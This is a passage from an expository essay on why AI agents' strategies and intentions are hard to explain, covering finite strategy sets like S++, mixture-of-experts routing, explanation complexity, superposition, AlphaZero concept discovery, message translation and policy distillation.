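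The brief move to Bully-Punish shows that better predictions do not make an agent more reliable. If the two copies had started by promising to cooperate, both would have broken the promise as soon as cheating looked profitable. However, AlegAATr checks whether punishment is likely to bring the partner back to cooperation, and the result can change which generator it follows, whereas a plain trigger strategy uses only points. The statement "I am punishing you so that we can cooperate again" is therefore closer to the truth for AlegAATr than for the trigger strategy alone.

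The AlegAATr experiments did not include such messages, but the same group has used the checkers' output to produce explanations for a simulated robot. *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, by Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, describes a robot that arranges nine blocks on a table, with AlegAATr choosing its actions. Fixed templates turn the data into three kinds of statement: which assumptions are false, how likely the robot is to succeed, and how that likelihood would change if a given assumption changed. In one trial, the robot estimated its chance of success at about 0.05 and reported that the chance would be 0.75 if it could grip the blocks it had to place. A little later it could grip them, and the estimate rose to about 0.75. The robot then reported that the chance would be 0.90 if another assumption, about its reach, also held.

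The match between the two figures of 0.75 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same model produced both from nearly the same inputs. Better evidence comes from 19 trials that Cao and colleagues held back from training. The model would rate a successful trial above a failed one about 92% of the time, and its probabilities were off by about 9 percentage points on average. With so few trials, both estimates are rough.

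AlegAATr's explanations are also less certain to be faithful than those of S#. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, estimates the chance of success for these statements, but AlegAATr uses separate predictions to choose its next action. "I am likely to fail" may therefore be an accurate forecast without describing the calculation that made the robot act as it did. The list of false assumptions comes closer, since AlegAATr's choices also depend on checks of this kind.

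Cao and colleagues judged for themselves whether the explanations made sense, and had not yet tested them on users. They also chose the labels, such as "hasPossession", and point out that other people would need whole sentences about what the robot senses or is trying to do. They suggest that a language model might write those sentences in place of the templates.

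## Why a finite set of named strategies is easier to explain

Crandall and colleagues argue that S# can describe its plans because of the way S++ makes decisions. Spelled out, their argument has four premises:

1. A short message is enough to identify the strategy in force.
2. Each strategy corresponds to an idea people already have, such as fairness, threat or forgiveness.
3. The agent follows the strategy for several rounds, so the message stays true long enough to be useful.
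4. The named strategy produces the behaviour, so the message is faithful.

Only the claim about short messages requires a finite set. The rest depends on what the set contains and how the agent uses it.

### How short the message can be

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and picking out one of N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits. For the 13 experts of S++ this is about 3.7 bits, so four well-chosen questions always suffice. A partner also needs to know whether a trigger strategy is making its offer or punishing. This splits five of the experts into two conditions each, for a total of 18 conditions, or 4.2 bits. The average can be lower because S++ follows some experts more often than others. If it follows one expert 90% of the time and divides the rest evenly among the other 12, a report of the current expert carries only about 0.8 bits on average.

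An arbitrary policy takes far more bits to specify than a choice from a finite set of named strategies. A round of the Prisoner's Dilemma has four possible outcomes, so a policy that looks only at the last round has to assign a move to each of four cases, which takes 4 bits. With a memory of two rounds there are 16 cases, and with a memory of n rounds there are 4ⁿ. A five-round policy therefore takes 1,024 bits, and a ten-round policy takes more than a million. Specifying opening moves, or probabilities such as 0.83 instead of fixed moves, would take more bits still.

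However, the comparison overstates the advantage of S++. Its 3.7 bits only identify an entry in a list, which the partner must already have. If an agent switched between two networks with a billion weights each, a single bit would identify the one in use, but the partner could not use that bit to predict the next move.

### Where the partner gets the list

People who play against S++ already know most of the strategies on its list. Someone who reads "I will punish you if you cheat, and then forgive you" can understand it without explanation because they have encountered threats and forgiveness many times before.

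Suppose instead that the 13 strategies were stored as unlabelled tables, and the agent announced "strategy 7". If strategy 7 looks only at the last round, its table has four rows:

| Last round | Next move |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | Cooperate |
| Only the partner defected | Defect |
| Only the agent defected | Cooperate |
| Both defected | Defect |

A patient reader of the table will notice that the agent copies its partner's last move, a strategy called tit for tat. With a memory of five rounds, the table has 1,024 rows and may have no pattern to notice. There are about 10³⁰⁸ such tables, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows at most 10⁸⁰ sentences of 20 words, so almost none of the tables can be described exactly in a sentence of that length. A sentence might still describe many of them roughly. Strategies with everyday names are rare exceptions, and S++ contains them because its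 designers built it around compromises and punishments.

The model-based learner, one of the 13 experts, does not fit the premise. The description "I am working out the best reply to you" is true of it in every game, but the partner can't tell from it whether to expect exploitation or surrender.

The list of named strategies grows as people learn new ones and name them. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, note that AlphaGo, the Go program that defeated leading professionals, revolutionised people's understanding of the game. A move that nobody can explain today may be a standard idea in ten years, but that is little help to the machine's partner in the current game.

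### How long the message stays true

If S++ chose an expert every round, its partner would need a new message each time and could plan only one move ahead. The delay between choices helps, but how much depends on the stage of the game. An announcement may soon be out of date if S++ is still trying out experts, but it may hold for the rest of the game once both players have settled into cooperation.

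A neural network's policy can stay fixed after training ends, which makes it more constant than S++. But that policy may take a million bits to write down, and an output short enough to report, such as this round's 0.83, may change next round. An expert is useful in an explanation because it has a short name and stays in use for a while.

### A faithful name and a missing reason

In S#, a threat and the punishment that follows come from the same expert. Only one expert is in charge at a time, so its name describes everything the agent does until S# next chooses an expert. If the 13 experts voted on each move instead, the agent's moves over a series of rounds could differ from what any single expert would do, and then no expert's name would describe the agent.

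Even a faithful name leaves out why the algorithm selected the strategy. In the earlier example, four rounds of mutual defection lowered the aspiration level from 3 far enough to admit an expert that averages 2.5 points by taking turns. One can calculate what would have kept it out. With R for the average payoff in those four rounds, the aspiration level stays above 2.5 only if

0.656 × 3 + 0.344 × R > 2.5,

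which means that R must be more than about 1.55. If the players had cooperated in two of the four rounds and defected in the others, R would have been 2, and the expert would have stayed ineligible. One cooperative round would have given 1.5, which is just too little.

The numbers in S++ could therefore support a true statement such as "I am willing to take turns now because we have hardly cooperated lately." S#'s messages do not include this calculation. A complete explanation would also have to include how the algorithm chose among the eligible experts, since satisficing does not require it to choose the best one.

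### Finite sets without names

A decision tree reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no questions. If each path has 12 questions, the tree can have 4,096 endpoints, all of them explicit. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. He notes that this can refer to the size of the whole model or to the work needed for one output. The tree does badly on size but well on work, since one output takes only 12 steps. Lipton concludes that a deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, a 2026 comparison of readable models, limits the depth of its trees to keep them simulatable.

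This difference matters for intentions because a single path explains the move the agent has just made, while a promise covers situations that have not yet arisen, which lie on other branches. Under the test Weld and Bansal propose, people should be able to predict how a change in the input will change the output. This is closer to what a partner needs, since "What will you do if I cheat?" is a question of this kind. Lipton also requires decomposability, meaning that each part of a model has an intuitive explanation. A trigger strategy meets this requirement because its parts are an offer, a running total and a punishment, but a table of 1,024 rows does not, even though looking up a row takes only a moment.

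Hierarchical reinforcement learning produces sets that are closer to S++ in structure. An upper layer chooses among several lower-level policies, called skills, and often keeps to one for many steps. Some methods discover skills automatically by numbering them and rewarding behaviour from which a second network can predict the number. The skills then differ from one another, and the label "skill 14" accurately identifies the one in use. But training only requires that the second network can distinguish skill 14 from the others, so the skill may be something familiar, such as running forwards, or a twitch that people have no word for.

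Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, built an agent whose finite set consists entirely of neural networks. The agent plays Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make onion soup together, with partners it has never met. Ni and colleagues first trained ten pairs of cooks, then grouped the pairs by how well they played with one another. The similarity of pairs A and B is

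s(A, B) = (score of A's first cook with B's second + score of B's first with A's second) / (A's own score + B's own score).

If each pair earns 200 points by itself and the two mixed pairs earn 180 and 160, the similarity is 340/400, or 0.85. Each group has one network trained to cooperate with its members. During a game, the agent guesses which group its new partner resembles and uses that group's network. One kitchen had three groups, so identifying the network in use takes less than 1.6 bits.

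This message is shorter than the one S++ needs, and it names the network that chooses the actions. But "network 2" means only "the one trained with the second group", and the pairs in that group were put together because their scores combine well. Ni and colleagues also found that the agent did about equally well with any number of groups from two to five, which suggests that the groups are not sharply distinct styles of cooking. The agent has 44 named intentions, such as picking up an onion from the pile, but it uses them to model its partner, and its own networks are only numbered.

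### The sub-networks of language models

Many large language models are mixture-of-experts models, in which some layers consist of many small networks and a router picks a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). These networks, called experts, also form a finite set, but they are not complete strategies like those of S++. A list of the active experts might still help explain what the model is doing if each had a clear speciality, but researchers disagree about whether they do.

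Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) are optimistic in *The Expert Strikes Back*. For hundreds of sub-networks in three models, they collected the 20 passages in which each contributed most and had a language model write a one-sentence label. The language model then used the label to distinguish new passages in which that sub-network was active from passages in which others were active. Most labels scored above 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Typical specialities were narrow, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. They also tested 30 sub-networks on sentences written to fit their labels. The sub-network whose label matched the sentence was usually among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the expected word. They still advise treating the labels as tentative summaries.

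*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) found much less unity within each sub-network. Lasy and colleagues took the 20 text features that best predict when the router will pick a given sub-network and grouped them by meaning. A sub-network with one speciality would have all its features in one group, while random assignment would spread them over about 16.6 groups. In OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, the average was 11.3 groups. Lasy and colleagues suggest that mixing unrelated jobs is efficient because jobs that seldom come up together seldom interfere with each other. Explanations that list several such jobs predicted the router's choices better than an earlier method, scoring 0.49 against 0.30.

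Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of evidence. Herbst and colleagues label a sub-network by the passages where it matters most, while Lasy and colleagues try to account for every time the router uses it. Both studied the open model OLMoE-1B-7B, so a difference between models can't be the whole explanation. A sub-network could have one prominent job and many minor ones.

Other work supports intermediate views. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) reports that sub-networks divide broad domains into narrower fields, such as Java and front-end web code. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) describes a "standing committee" of sub-networks that the router uses whatever the domain. According to *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026), the router responds to the geometry of the model's internal states, which may or may not match the subject matter. Designers can also try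 to make sub-networks readable. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) describes some that specialise in superlatives or weather systems, though a conventional router trained the same way produced groups of similar quality.

Even with perfect labels for the sub-networks, the router's choices would not be stated intentions. For each token, OLMoE-1B-7B uses 8 of 64 sub-networks in each of its 16 layers. That allows about 4.4 billion combinations per layer, so reporting the full selection takes about 513 bits, and the selection can change with the next token. A label such as "closing a LaTeX bracket" also describes a step in producing text rather than what the agent plans to do later.

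### How hard it is to compute an explanation

Lipton leaves it to the reader to decide what counts as reasonable time. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, replace that judgement with a mathematical measure, namely how fast the work of answering a question about a model grows with the model's size. They treat a model as a function that takes n yes-or-no inputs and returns yes or no. They then ask four questions about it:

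- Minimum change required: can changing at most k inputs change the output?
- Minimum sufficient reason: are there at most k inputs whose values fix the output, whatever the others are?
- Check sufficient reason: does a particular set of inputs fix the output in this way?
- Count completions: with some inputs fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give the output yes?

Suppose an agent cooperates if its partner cooperated in the last round, or in both of the two rounds before that. If the partner's last three moves were defect, cooperate, defect, the agent defects.

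If the partner had cooperated in the last round, that change alone would have made the agent cooperate. The smallest sufficient reason for the agent's defection has two inputs, the partner's defections in the last round and three rounds ago. Given those, the move in between makes no difference. The last defection alone is not sufficient, because one of the four possible combinations of the two earlier moves, cooperation in both, would have led the agent to cooperate. The agent could say, "I defected because you defected last round and three rounds ago. If you had cooperated last round, I would have too."

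Three binary inputs give only eight cases, which anyone can check. The moves of both players over 50 rounds give 100 inputs and about 10³⁰ cases, so a usable method can't try each one. Barceló and colleagues compare three kinds of model. Free binary decision diagrams are like decision trees, but their branches can rejoin and no path tests the same input twice. Perceptrons are linear models that add up weighted inputs and compare the sum with a threshold. Multilayer perceptrons are ordinary neural networks.

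The small rule can be written in both simpler forms. As a diagram, it checks the last move and, if necessary, the two before it. As a perceptron, it gives 2 points for cooperation in the last round and 1 for cooperation in each of the two rounds before, and cooperates at 2 points or more. To find the minimum change that would flip a diagram's output, an algorithm works backwards from the endpoints, recording the fewest changes needed at each question. For a perceptron, it changes the most influential inputs first. Neither method has to check every case.

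| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | PTIME | PTIME | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | PTIME | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Check sufficient reason | PTIME | PTIME | coNP-complete |
| Count completions | PTIME | #P-complete | #P-complete |

An algorithm can solve a PTIME problem in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. A problem is in NP if every correct "yes" has a proof that a program can check that quickly, and in coNP if every correct "no" has one. Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that would be in NP if a program could get answers to NP questions in a single step. #P contains problems of counting solutions. A complete problem is at least as hard as any other in its class. No fast general method therefore exists for any of the complete problems in the table unless P equals NP,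 which most experts doubt but nobody has ruled out.

Decision diagrams are easier than multilayer networks on all four questions, and perceptrons are easier on three. Depth also seems to matter. Barceló and colleagues prove that, under further assumptions about complexity classes and the size of the weights, the minimum change is harder to find for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6.

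This supports part of the 2018 claim. A trigger strategy tracks only its phase and a running total, so its diagram grows slowly as the game gets longer. A program can therefore compute correct answers about it quickly. But the results concern the hardest cases, and some networks may be much easier to answer questions about. The results also measure work relative to the size of the model, and a diagram that behaves the same as a small network may have to be exponentially larger.

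The results also do not show that people will understand the answers. A computer can answer all four questions about the unlabelled table of 1,024 rows by going through the rows, but this does not make the table more meaningful. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability.

Later work complicates the ranking. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, ask which inputs are enough to fix the output in every situation, and compare this with the same question about a single decision:

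| Smallest sufficient set of inputs | For one decision | For every situation |
|---|---|---|
| Decision diagrams | NP-complete | PTIME |
| Perceptrons | PTIME | coNP-complete |
| Multilayer networks | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

For diagrams and networks, explaining the whole model is easier than explaining a single decision. A decision can have exponentially many minimal sufficient reasons, whereas the whole model has only one minimal set of inputs. But the explanation of the whole model is less informative. For the agent in the small example, it is "I look at your last three moves", which would hardly help a partner predict anything.

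*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) studies sets of models that vote. Explaining the vote can be hard even when every model is tiny, and the minimum-change question is NP-complete with just two linear models. Voting decision trees are easier to explain if their number is fixed, but the work can still grow as mᵏ for k trees with m endpoints each. For 13 trees with 20 endpoints, that is about 8 × 10¹⁶. If only one tree were used at a time, as with the experts of S++, explaining the current move would involve only 20 endpoints. S++ is therefore easy to explain largely because it chooses one strategy and follows it, which a finite set of strategies does not guarantee.

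### What readability costs

In the small games that Crandall and colleagues used, readability did not visibly reduce performance. S++ ranked above all its rivals, including the learner it contains that has no fixed description, which had an average rank of 8.5 when it played alone.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that the conflict between accuracy and interpretability is often a myth, at least when the data consist of features that mean something to people. In one of her examples, three short rules about age, sex and earlier offences predict re-arrest within two years about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial system whose workings are secret. Rudin also argued that a readable model can lead to better results, because people can find and correct its mistakes.

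Weld and Bansal describe a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia by adding up a separate curve for each feature, such as the patient's age, plus terms for pairs of features. Such models can compete with neural networks when there are a moderate number of meaningful features. The curves showed that asthma apparently lowered the risk of death, probably because patients with asthma had received prompt and aggressive treatment. A hospital that relied on the model might therefore have given them less care than they needed. Doctors could see the error and remove it by setting one term to zero. A neural network trained on the same data could have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing.

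The usual reply is that this evidence comes from problems where people had already found the right features. Individual pixels and sound samples mean little, and Weld and Bansal accept that readable methods may do worse than deep networks. Rudin's proposal for images is a network that compares parts of a picture with stored examples. This makes the last step readable, but a large network still carries out the earlier steps.

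Large games pose a further problem because they can have too many possible actions for an algorithm to consider them all. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, S++ compares four joint actions. Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and then move all their pieces simultaneously, has between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ joint actions per turn. Checking 10²¹ joint actions at a billion per second would take about 32,000 years, so S++ could not compute its compromises as it does in small games. Crandall and colleagues restricted their study to two-player games with perfect information and left games with more players to future work.

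Diplomacy players have names for their plans. "I will support you against Austria" is as clear as "I cooperate while you do", and an agent could choose among a dozen such promises. But each promise leaves open an enormous number of ways to move the pieces, so another process, in practice usually a neural network, has to narrow them down.

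## Why a neural network's policy is hard to put into human terms

The network that turns a promise like "I will support you against Austria" into moves may have millions of weights, but most of what makes it hard to describe is also present in a network with three units.

### One decision, number by number

Suppose a network plays the Prisoner's Dilemma and sees only the last round. Its inputs are p, which is 1 if the partner defected and 0 otherwise, and a, which is 1 if the agent itself defected. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs 0 if the sum is negative:

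unit 1 = 2p − 2a + 1

unit 2 = −2p + a + 1

unit 3 = p + a

The network then combines the three outputs,

total = −0.6 × unit 1 + 4 × unit 2 + 2 × unit 3 − 1.8,

and turns the total into a probability of cooperating, 1 / (1 + e^(−total)). Only four things can have happened in the last round:

| Last round | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total | Chance of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.83 |
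| Only the partner defected | 3 | 0 | 1 | −1.6 | 0.17 |
| Both defected | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.83 |
| Only the agent defected | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8.2 | 1.00 |

The last column is easy to read as, roughly, "punish, then forgive". The agent usually cooperates, usually defects after a cheat, and usually goes back to cooperating once both players have defected.

It is much harder to locate the punishing within the network. Unit 1 is most active after a cheat, but it is also active in two situations where the agent will probably cooperate, and deleting it only raises the chance of cooperating after a cheat to 0.55. The largest change between the first two rows comes from unit 2 becoming inactive, which lowers the total by 4, but unit 2 is just as inactive when the agent forgives. Unit 3 counts defections, and it raises the chance of cooperation even in the round when the agent punishes. Without it, the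 chance of cooperating after mutual defection would drop to 0.08, so the agent would hardly ever forgive.

No single part of the network means "punish", although the four rows together do. This hardly matters here, because those rows cover everything the network can do. Nobody can write out the table for a network that reads 50 rounds of play, so an explanation has to come from its parts or from a sample of its behaviour.

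### More features than units

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "the partner has just cheated". Ideally each unit would stand for one feature, but according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), this seems to be rare in large language models, where many units respond to several unrelated things. The proposed explanation, called superposition, is that a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions.

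For example, a layer with two units can store the three features "the partner cheated", "the partner apologised" and "the game is nearly over". Each gets an arrow of length 1, and the arrows are 120 degrees apart. To read a feature back, the network measures how far the activations point along its arrow. If only "cheated" is active, it reads 1 and the other two read −0.5, which the network can set to zero. If the partner cheated and then apologised, both features read only 0.5. Superposition therefore works well when features rarely occur together. *Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrates this in small networks that have to store five features in two dimensions, by varying how often each feature occurs. According to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), there are usually far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than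 combinations of them.

In these early tests, the experimenters defined the features themselves. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a more realistic test, which starts from a language model layer of 8,192 neurons, only a few of which can be active at a time. An ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons, an eighth as many, then learned to reproduce that layer's outputs closely, with a normalised error of 0.078. This is what one would expect if each ordinary neuron represents several features.

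An agent's policy affects which features it sees together. Suppose an agent never gives a partner who cheated the chance to apologise. Its encodings of "cheated" and "apologised" can then overlap while causing almost no errors in the situations it meets. But the overlap may distort its estimate of what would happen if it gave the partner that chance, making the worse action look better. The agent then keeps avoiding the situations that would correct the mistake. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs cases where this happens even though the agent's encoding is optimal for the situations it meets.

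The main reply is that researchers can often separate the overlapping directions after training. One method, dictionary learning, searches for a long list of directions such that each pattern of activations is the sum of only a few of them. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports using it to extract interpretable features from Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Superposition may also be avoidable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, attributes it to architectures that permit it, and suggests limiting how many units can take part in processing any one input. The review also warns that units with several meanings do not prove superposition. The three-unit network, for example, has more units than inputs and still mixes their roles.

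Even a perfect list of a network's features would not describe its policy, just as Chalmers's list of active concepts does not reveal a goal. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) therefore grades evidence on a scale from showing that a feature is present to explaining the network's computation. A statement about what the agent will do needs evidence near the top of that scale.

### Several algorithms, one network

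Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer networks into algorithms that people can read. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether its standards pick out a single algorithm. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. An agent that defects whenever the players' last moves differed is computing XOR, and could describe itself in either of these ways:

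- "I defect if you cheated me or I cheated you."
- "I defect if anybody defected, unless we both did."

The two sentences always predict the same move. But they involve different intermediate steps, and only one of them uses the idea of cheating.

Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations in both directions. Starting from the network, they ran every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They found an average of 536 ways to label the units in each sub-network as logic gates that fitted the activations, or 45,543 in total. Starting from the algorithms, they took two candidates and looked for units that could be carrying out the intermediate steps. A match counted only if overwriting the activations of those units changed the output just as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

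The problem got worse as the networks grew. When the hidden layers went from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in one direction and from 8 to 3,700 in the other. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, though the effect levelled off at about four gates. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid sub-networks. These networks are all far simpler than a modern language model, and Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear at scale, but they say somebody would then have to show why.

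One response is to stop asking for a unique explanation and accept any that lets us predict and control the network. That is enough for a partner in a game, who can understand both sentences about defecting and rely on the agent to keep to either. But the explanation may not be faithful to the network, since an agent that says "because you cheated me" is reporting a step that its network may not contain. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter standards, such as requiring an explanation to account for every state of the network and to justify leaving any part out. They found that choosing the simplest explanation was not enough. This is hardly a problem for S#, because programmers wrote its intermediate steps.

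### No reward for having a plan

Reinforcement learning usually trains an agent to maximise its expected future reward,

E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

where r₁ is the next reward and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Nothing in the formula rewards an agent for having settled on anything. The three-unit network starts afresh every round. Its punishment ends after one round because the record of the last round has changed, and no part of it ever decided how long to punish. A network that looked two rounds back could punish for two rounds in the same way. To its partner, this would look just like a commitment.

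Bratman gives two reasons for sticking to plans. One is that deliberation takes people time, but this doesn't apply to a simple network, which does the same amount of arithmetic whether or not it has a plan. The other is that people rely on each other's plans, which could matter a good deal in a repeated game. If partners cooperate only with a steady agent, steadiness earns points and training will favour it. But the points depend on steady behaviour, which a network can produce without storing a plan.

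Training may still produce plans, even though it doesn't require them. Many agents have a memory, a list of numbers that the network passes from one step to the next. The agents in *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) carry 256 such numbers, and training doesn't specify what they represent. They might hold a plan, a record of what the agent has seen, or some mixture. Other programs search ahead. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, compares long sequences of moves before it chooses a move, and the best sequence looks a lot like a plan. But it searches again on its next turn and may abandon that sequence. Experiments, for example with probes, are needed to find out whether a given network stores a plan.

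### Chess ideas without names

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, so some of its ideas may be ones that no person has ever had. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for such ideas and tried to teach them to grandmasters. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it by a direction v in the network's activations. To find one, they compare the line of play that AlphaZero prefers with lines that it rejects, and solve

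minimise Σ|vᵢ| subject to v · z(preferred, t) ≥ v · z(rejected, t) at every step t,

where z stands for the activations. The preferred line must therefore show at least as much of the concept as the others all the way along. Minimising the sum keeps v simple, with most of its entries at zero. For concepts that AlphaZero tries to avoid, the inequality is reversed.

Schut and colleagues then eliminated most of the candidate concepts in two stages. To check that a concept was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. To check for novelty, they kept only the concepts they could reconstruct better from activations in AlphaZero's games than from activations in human games, which removed 27.1%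 of the rest. In one late layer, activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions, compared with 7,857 for grandmasters' games, which suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something extra.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. They first solved puzzles that illustrated three or four concepts each. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, without any names or descriptions of the concepts, and finally tried new ones. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

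| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The four grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. This is encouraging, but a study of four people can only be a proof of concept. The new puzzles may have been easier, and the grandmasters may just have learned to look for stranger moves. A control group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have helped to rule out these explanations. Schut and colleagues ran that control only on the machine student, which learned much less from random positions.

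One puzzle shows why such ideas are hard to name. The grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero moved it to g5, waited for a black pawn to attack it, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. Each element is familiar to chess players, but the combination surprised the grandmaster. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for "strategic and prophylactic goals", but that description also fits many other good plans. They point out that any description in existing words will resemble existing ideas, and that a really new concept may need a new word.

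Still, human and machine concepts overlap considerably. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately read many human chess concepts from the trained network, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game and nothing in its training encouraged human-like play. People can apparently learn some of the remaining concepts from examples, but this is slow and of little help to a partner in the middle of a game.

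### Translating a machine's messages

Andreas and colleagues studied pairs of neural network agents that learned to coordinate by sending each other lists of 64 numbers. No bilingual speaker could translate these messages, so the researchers defined two messages as having the same meaning if they lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation.

Let s be the speaker's situation, c what the listener can see, and z the message. By Bayes' rule, the listener should believe

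β(s | z, c) = p(z | s) p(s, c) / Σ p(z | s′) p(s′, c),

where the sum runs over all situations s′ the speaker might be in. The mismatch between z and a possible translation z′ is the average, over the contexts in which people or agents would use them, of

Σ β(s | z, c) ln [β(s | z, c) / β(s | z′, c)].

The mismatch is 0 if the two beliefs are identical and grows as they diverge. The best translation is the human phrase with the smallest mismatch.

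In one of their games, two cars that cannot see each other have to get across an intersection. Say the other car is equally likely to be approaching the crossing, on it, or past it. It sends a certain message in 20% of the cases where it is approaching, in 80% of those where it is on the crossing, and never once it is past. The table compares the resulting beliefs with those from two human phrases (all the numbers are invented):

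| Message | Approaching | On the crossing | Past it | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's message | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | – |
| "Near the crossing" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.19 |
| "I'm crossing" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.04 |

So the translation is "I'm crossing". Andreas and colleagues prove that a good match also limits the loss in performance. In a simplified game with one message, one action and rewards between 0 and 1, a rational listener who gets translations with mismatch D loses at most √(2D) in average reward. For this message the bound is 0.30, which is rather loose.

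The definition fails when the car's messages describe its plans. Suppose the car sends one message when it has stopped at the crossing and will wait, and another when it has stopped there and is about to go. Both messages lead to the same belief about where the car is, so the mismatch between them is 0 and both translate as "at the crossing", although confusing them could cause a crash. One could add the plan to the speaker's situation s, but someone would first have to find the plan. Andreas and colleagues instead left memory out of the model they used for translating, although their agents' messages depended on memory as well as on current observations, and a plan would most likely be in that memory.

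The method also always returns the closest available phrase, even when that phrase is a poor match. And the phrase that gives the listener the most accurate belief may not lead to the best action. Andreas and colleagues imagine a language whose only words for the number of sides of a shape are "few" and "many". A listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the target, a large hexagon. The other shapes are a small one with many sides and a large one with few. "Many" is the more accurate translation of "hexagon", but only "few" ensures that the listener pulls the right lever. Andreas and colleagues chose accuracy because they wanted people to understand the agents as well as work with them. Translating only for results could turn an agent's message into whatever threat worked best.

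The method did well at naming colours and describing birds. It did worst at driving, the only one of the three tasks that takes many steps and calls for a plan. In the driving task, a simulated human listener had to tell from a translated message which of two situations the car was in. It was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With messages from human drivers it was right 77% of the time, and the agents understood each other's messages 85% of the time.

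### Training a tree to imitate a network

Instead of interpreting the network, one can train a readable model to copy what it does. This is distillation into a simpler policy, and it usually goes like this:

1. The network plays, and a program records each situation and the action the network chose.
2. A learning algorithm fits a small decision tree to the record.
3. The tree plays, and the network supplies the action it would have chosen in every situation the tree gets into.
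4. The program adds these to the record, the algorithm fits a new tree, and the last two steps repeat.

A tree trained only on the network's games never learns to recover from mistakes of its own, because the network doesn't make them. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* that letting the simpler model play during training works better than having it copy only the network's games.

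*MoËT* (2019), a method that combines several trees, distinguishes a student's fidelity, which is how closely its actions match the network's, from the reward it earns. A student can do well on one measure and badly on the other. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) proves this with a row of positions that has a prize near each end. The best policy walks left and, at one position, steps down to collect the larger prize. In a version with 30 steps, a student that always goes left agrees with this policy 97% of the time but earns nothing because it never steps down, while a student that always goes right agrees 3% of the time and earns almost as much as the best policy.

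If a punishing agent's partner cheats once in 100 rounds and the agent punishes for one round, the description "I always cooperate" has a fidelity of 99%. But it leaves out the threat of punishment, which may be why the partner cheats so seldom.

VIPER, the algorithm that Bastani and colleagues propose, reduces this problem by giving more weight to situations where a mistake would do more harm. The weight is the network's value estimate for its own action minus its estimate for the worst available action. In the video game Pong, for example, the paddle's movement matters a lot just before the ball arrives and very little when the ball is moving away. But the weights help only if the record contains situations where a mistake would do serious harm. If no partner ever cheats during training, the tree has no example of punishment to learn from.

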